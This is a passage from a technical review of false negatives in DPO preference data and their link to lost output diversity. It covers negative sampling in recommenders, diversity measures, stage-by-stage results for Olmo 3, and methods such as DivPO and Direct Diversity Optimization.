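| No DPO | 0.0495 | 0.0430 |
| Random product | 0.0491 | 0.0437 |
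| Highest-scoring product | 0.0497 | 0.0438 |
| Random draw from the top 50 | 0.0521 | 0.0463 |

Rejecting the highest-scoring product was hardly better than rejecting a random one. Drawing the rejected product from the top 50 raised NDCG@5 by about 5% over rejecting the highest-scoring one. Among pool sizes of 10, 20, 50 and 100, 50 worked best. Huang and colleagues explain that smaller pools repeat too many false negatives and larger ones contain too many easy products.

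The results fit that explanation but don't prove it. Drawing from a pool also makes the negatives more varied, which could help even if all of them were true negatives. A more direct test would count how often each rule rejected a product that the customer later chose.

The row without DPO may not show the same network with only DPO removed, because its scores are identical to those of HM4SR, an earlier recommender. The comparison among the three ways of choosing negatives doesn't depend on that row.

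An example from Huang and colleagues shows how hard it is to recognize a false negative even here. A customer had chosen a flying-hoop toy and an Iron Man figure. HM4SR recommended a Spider-Man figure, but the next product in the customer's history was a flying toy, which RoDPO ranked higher. Huang and colleagues treat the Spider-Man figure as a misleading match, but someone who chose Iron Man might well have liked it too.

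### Using the same idea for language

Audits of preference data have found acceptable answers among those marked as rejected. This contradicts Huang and colleagues, who present false negatives as a problem for recommendation and describe the negatives in language data as "strictly incorrect". Open-ended text is a harder case than recommendation, because nobody can list all the acceptable answers to a prompt. A recommender has a fixed catalog, so researchers can score every option and see which ones gain probability when another loses it. Customers' later choices also reveal some of the false negatives, though customers may also like products they never choose.

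Drawing negatives at random helps only if most candidates in the pool are true negatives. If a model already refuses an unsafe request, its 50 most likely answers may all be refusals, so a randomly drawn negative would still be an acceptable answer. Random drawing would spread the damage over many wordings instead of concentrating it on "I won't assist with this", but it wouldn't teach the model to refuse. The method also needs many candidates, but a pipeline that samples four responses per prompt has only three left after choosing the best.

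The table compares these corrections with three discussed earlier: losses that model ties, filtering by CHES score, and reverse pairs.

| Correction | What it assumes | What the developer needs to know | Which problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased loss | False negatives occur at a stable rate | The rate, plus many negatives and representative positives | Acceptable answers among unjudged samples, on average |
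| Robust DPO | Errors reverse labels at random, at one rate below 50% | The error rate | Reversed labels |
| Label smoothing | Every pair is equally doubtful | How doubtful the labels are | Ties and slight preferences, if the setting can vary by pair |
| Losses that model ties | Someone can recognize a tie | Which pairs are tied | Equally good answers |
| DPO-Positive | The chosen response should not become less likely | How strong to make the penalty | Loss of the chosen response; no direct protection for the rejected one |
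| Bounded DPO | Suppressing the rejected response should bring limited benefit | How to mix the two models | Excessive suppression of equal or slightly worse answers |
| Uncertainty-penalized DPO | Reward models disagree about doubtful answers | An uncertainty for each response | Some ambiguous pairs, but not ties that the reward models agree on |
| CHES filtering | Similar hidden states predict displacement | The model's hidden states for both responses | Harmful similarity, whether or not the label is correct |
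| Reverse pairs | The rejected response suits another natural prompt | A prompt that it satisfies | Boundary failures |
| Drawing from the top K | Most of the pool consists of true negatives | Scores for many candidates and a suitable pool size | Repeated rejection of the same acceptable option |

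## Studies of trained models: how much lost diversity comes from rejected alternatives

If training on false negatives suppresses acceptable answers, trained models should give a narrower range of answers than untrained ones, and they often do. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on prompts where every option should be equally likely, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. But false negatives are only one possible cause, and models also narrow at stages other than training on preference pairs.

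### Diversity of wording, meaning and solutions

Researchers measure diversity by sampling many responses to the same prompt and comparing them. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured lexical diversity (variety in wording) by counting the distinct word sequences in a set of responses and dividing by the number expected from random draws.

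Semantic diversity concerns meaning. An embedding model turns each of $K$ responses into a vector $v_i$, and the measure is the average distance between them:

$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\big).$$

Our two refusals differ in wording but hardly in meaning, so a model that stops writing one of them loses lexical diversity but almost no semantic diversity. The Vendi score measures semantic diversity as an effective number of different responses. For example, a set of sixteen responses with eight copies each of two unrelated answers would score 2.

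More diversity isn't always better, so Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with a target, such as the answers people gave to a survey. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses are the same:

$$C = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2.$$

If a model writes one of two refusals 90% of the time and the other 10%, its collision probability $C$ is 0.82, and its effective number of choices, $1/C$, is about 1.2. The model's collision probability divided by the target's is above 1 if the model is too narrow and below 1 if it is too varied.

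A model also loses diversity when it stops making mistakes, but that loss is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated $D$ a second time using only the correct responses, to measure diversity across valid solutions.

### The stage at which diversity disappears

Early studies had mixed results on when models lose diversity. According to Skobelev and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced diversity in summarization but made no meaningful difference in instruction following. Later studies attributed the loss to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning tasks and to DPO in storytelling. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a later study in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After preference training, for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions,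 all of a model's answers to the same question had the same meaning.

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, sampling 16 responses per prompt. The Think models, which reason before answering, first learned from the answers of two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with examples from more sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning, while the RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of the base model's semantic diversity that remained after each stage:

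| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | 93% |

DPO accounts for 4 of the 62 points that Think lost (about 6%) and 23 of the 66 that Instruct lost (about 35%), so false negatives during DPO can explain at most those shares of the loss. The shares depend on the order of training, because Think had little diversity left when DPO began. DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity Think had at that point and more than a third of what Instruct had. It might have removed more from a model that had skipped fine-tuning.

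It is also unknown how many of the rejected responses were acceptable. Many of the Olmo 3 pairs are labeled according to the size of the model that wrote each response, and Karouzos and colleagues did not audit the pairs.

On a creative-writing task, Think's lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained models used varied wording to express similar content. This suggests that the loss of paraphrases, such as a second wording of a refusal, is not the main cause of the lost diversity, although the base model's low lexical score of 0.23 may partly reflect repetitive text.

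Some of the lost diversity was harmless because it came from incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues considered only correct programs on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, less than 10% of the drop in diversity remained. The remaining share was 57–64% in mathematics and 83% on IFEval, the instruction-following test. These figures cover all of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of DPO.

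### Other explanations for the narrowing

A taste for familiar text could have the same effect as careless labeling. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people reward a response partly for being typical, which they measure by its probability under a base model:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. A test of this formula used 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer in which both responses had the same correctness rating. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. But equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, so some of this preference may be deserved.

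If several responses are equally useful, the ideal model after preference training gives them probabilities proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the most likely responses even more likely. But the estimates of $\alpha$ can't be used directly in this formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. At $\beta = 0.1$, using an $\alpha$ of 0.57 directly would give $\gamma = 6.7$. For responses of 100 tokens, the equivalent weight on the whole response is 0.0057, which gives a $\gamma$ of only about 1.06.

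The bias could still have a large effect. A response one standard deviation more typical than another had odds of about 1.42 to 1 of beating it, or a 59% chance. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal-odds formula turns that slight preference into a 33-fold change in the odds.

This explanation overlaps with false negatives, because when two jokes are equally good and the familiar one is preferred more often, the unfamiliar one is more often a false negative. Its distinctive claim is that these errors all favor the familiar answer, so they don't cancel out as random errors can.

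As the ideal-odds formula shows, preference training can amplify majority preferences even when every label is accurate. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) attribute the loss of diversity to this amplification, which they trace to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They argue that the amplification also removes harmless variation, such as the choice between two synonyms.

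Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty into two parts with separate weights:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \lambda H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is larger when the model spreads its probability over more responses, and the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is larger when it writes text that the reference model finds unlikely. Setting $\lambda = \beta$ restores the ordinary objective. If $p$ is the share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the ideal odds are

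$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\beta/\lambda}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the factor by which an 80% preference multiplies the odds from about a million to 1,024. For a tie, that factor is 1, and the same change in $\lambda$ reduces reference odds of 9 to 1 to 3 to 1.

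Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic-HH with this objective. In stories about a doctor, the model trained with DPO kept reusing one name and one family relationship. The new objective made the stories more varied and damaged the text less than raising the sampling temperature did. It used ordinary preference pairs, so developers can regain some diversity without relabeling data. The result doesn't rule out false negatives as a cause of the lost diversity, because a larger entropy term would also soften their effect.

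Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, describe a related problem that occurs even without labeling errors. They prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO and similar losses can't improve a model on prompts where it is poor without making it worse on prompts where it is already ideal. Suppose a reference model writes two answers 60% and 40% of the time, exactly matching people's preferences. DPO applies those preferences again, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the model that minimizes its loss writes the first answer 98.9% of the time.

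The last explanation is narrow supervised fine-tuning data, which involves no rejected answers. A model that imitates narrow examples will be narrow too, as the case of Think's two teachers suggests. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how researchers traced one recurring story pattern, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data.

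But imitation can also make output more varied. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's survey responses. Three started out too narrow, with typical collision ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and training on enough examples brought all four close to the human level of 1. Some models started out too varied on programming solutions, and fine-tuning also moved those toward the human level.

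The explanations predict different things:

| Cause | When and how output should narrow | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers marked as rejected | During preference training, with more narrowing when there are more false negatives | Remove or relabel those answers |
| A taste for familiar text | During preference training, toward answers the base model already favored | Stop familiar answers from winning ties |
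| Amplified majority preferences | During preference training, even with accurate labels | Keep the pairs and change the penalty |
| Narrow examples | During supervised fine-tuning | Imitate more varied sources |

Prompting can recover some of the missing answers. *Verbalized Sampling* prompts a model for several responses with their probabilities. In creative writing, this raised semantic diversity to 1.6–2.1 times its usual level and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Training had therefore made many alternatives hard to sample without erasing them, and any of the four causes could have had this effect.

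### Rejecting common answers on purpose

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on deliberate false negatives. Their method, DivPO, uses the ordinary DPO loss but samples many responses to each prompt, then marks the rarest high-scoring response as chosen and the most common low-scoring one as rejected.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct generated a fictional person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. Every output in that format counted as valid and equally good. The DPO baseline's training pairs always matched a valid chosen output with an invalid rejected one, so they contained no false negatives by that standard. DivPO added pairs of two valid outputs, with the more common one marked as rejected.

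The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs, averaged over the three details. The last column multiplies the published diversity by the number of valid outputs:

| Training | Valid outputs | Distinct values per valid output | Distinct values in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| DPO, fixed data | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,030 |
| DPO, new samples during training | 100.0% | 8.5% | 850 |
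| DivPO, fixed data | 98.7% | 45.0% | 4,440 |
| DivPO, new samples during training | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

With fixed data, the apparent loss of diversity under DPO may be an artifact of sample size. The trained model produced more than twice as many valid outputs as the untrained one, and repeats become more common as a sample grows. With new samples, the narrowing was real, because the model produced fewer distinct values in total despite having more valid outputs. A model can therefore narrow without any valid answer being marked as rejected. But an invalid output can contain a good name, and rejecting the whole output may make that name less likely.

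DivPO had the opposite result: variety increased, even though each added pair rejected a valid answer. The effect of false negatives therefore depends on which acceptable answers are rejected. Rejecting the most common answers spreads probability to the others, whereas rejecting unfamiliar ones, as a preference for typical text would, concentrates it. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that the effect depends on how often an answer appears among the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones.

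Lanchantin and colleagues also trained on 10,000 ordinary user prompts. In one setting, 32 responses to a prompt contained 1,178 distinct words with DivPO and 995 with DPO, although the DivPO responses were slightly shorter. DivPO also had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, at 44.1% against 41.3%. But DivPO changes the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones, so these gains don't show how much harm the rejections in the DPO baseline did.

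### Keeping several successful routes

An online shopping agent can often reach the same product by searching, filtering or browsing a brand's page. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, tried to preserve such alternatives. They took a successful run, went back to a point partway through and had a large model propose up to three other actions. The model then continued the run from each one to see whether it also led to success.

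When one action succeeded and another failed, the method used the ordinary DPO loss. When actions $u$ and $v$ both succeeded, it trained the model toward the odds

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(u\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x)}\right)^{\kappa}.$$

At $\kappa = 1$, the reference model's odds stay the same, and at $\kappa = 0$ the two actions become equally likely. Ko and colleagues used $\kappa = 0.5$, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1.

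They trained Qwen3-1.7B for two text-based puzzle environments and an online shop. Every preference method started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same sets of actions. Coverage is the number of distinct successful routes divided by the number of attempts, after merging trivial variants:

| Training | Tasks solved | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 66% | 0.36 |
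| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DivPO, pairs selected by frequency | 67% | 0.32 |
| DivPO, pairs selected by probability | 69% | 0.33 |
| Tie-aware DPO, Rao–Kupper | 65% | 0.31 |
| Tie-aware DPO, Davidson | 60% | 0.31 |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | 76% | 0.40 |

DPO solved slightly more tasks than the fine-tuned model but found fewer ways to solve them. Direct Diversity Optimization improved both. Raising DPO's sampling temperature to 1.5 brought its coverage to 0.39, but it still solved only 67% of tasks. When Ko and colleagues changed one action in a successful run in one of the puzzle environments, the model trained with Direct Diversity Optimization recovered 75.2% of the time, against 69.7% for DPO.

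These results don't isolate the effect of false negatives, because Ko and colleagues don't say whether the training pairs for their DPO baseline ever ranked one successful action above another. If the pairs only compared successes with failures, the baseline lost diversity without any false negatives. If some pairs also ranked successes, the new method both removed those rankings and evened out the probabilities of successful actions, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

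A test in one of the puzzle environments helps separate the two changes. With $\kappa = 1$, the loss treats successful actions as ties and keeps their original odds. Coverage was 0.42, about the same as DPO's 0.43 and below the fine-tuned model's 0.49. With $\kappa = 0.5$, it rose to 0.52. The improvement therefore seems to come from raising the probability of the less likely routes, rather than from no longer ranking one success above another. The tie-aware losses also failed to improve average coverage, which is consistent with this explanation.

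### The missing comparison

Comparing a model before and after DPO shows how much diversity it lost at that stage, but not how much of the loss came from false negatives, because the same stage also removes bad answers, amplifies real preferences and rewards familiar text. The interventions above each change something else along with the false negatives, so they don't isolate that share either.

A direct test would keep the pairs and the training the same and change only the acceptable rejected responses. Judges would first rate every rejected response on its own, without seeing the chosen one. The researchers would then train copies of one fine-tuned model with the same loss and the same number of updates:

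| Version | Treatment of the preference data | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No change | Total narrowing during preference training |
| Removal | Drop pairs whose rejected response is acceptable | The effect of false negatives, together with having less data |
| Matched removal | Drop equally many pairs whose rejected response is bad | The effect of having less data |
| Relabeling | Include tied pairs in both orders | Whether treating equal answers alike preserves them |
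| Random labels | Give each tied pair one random label | Whether a consistent taste in close decisions matters |

The pairs dropped in the matched version should resemble the false negatives in length and in the similarity of their hidden states. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effects of displacement, which also affects correctly labeled pairs, for those of false negatives. They would also need to do several training runs per version and measure diversity only among acceptable responses. If the removal version kept more diversity than the matched one, the difference would be an estimate of how much diversity that model lost because of false negatives in that dataset.

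Thakur and colleagues made a similar comparison in text search. For language models, Djuhera and colleagues filtered out doubtful preference pairs but measured benchmark scores, not diversity. Karouzos and colleagues call for direct tests of how changes to training data affect diversity, but no published study appears to have tested how much diversity models lose when acceptable answers are marked as rejected.
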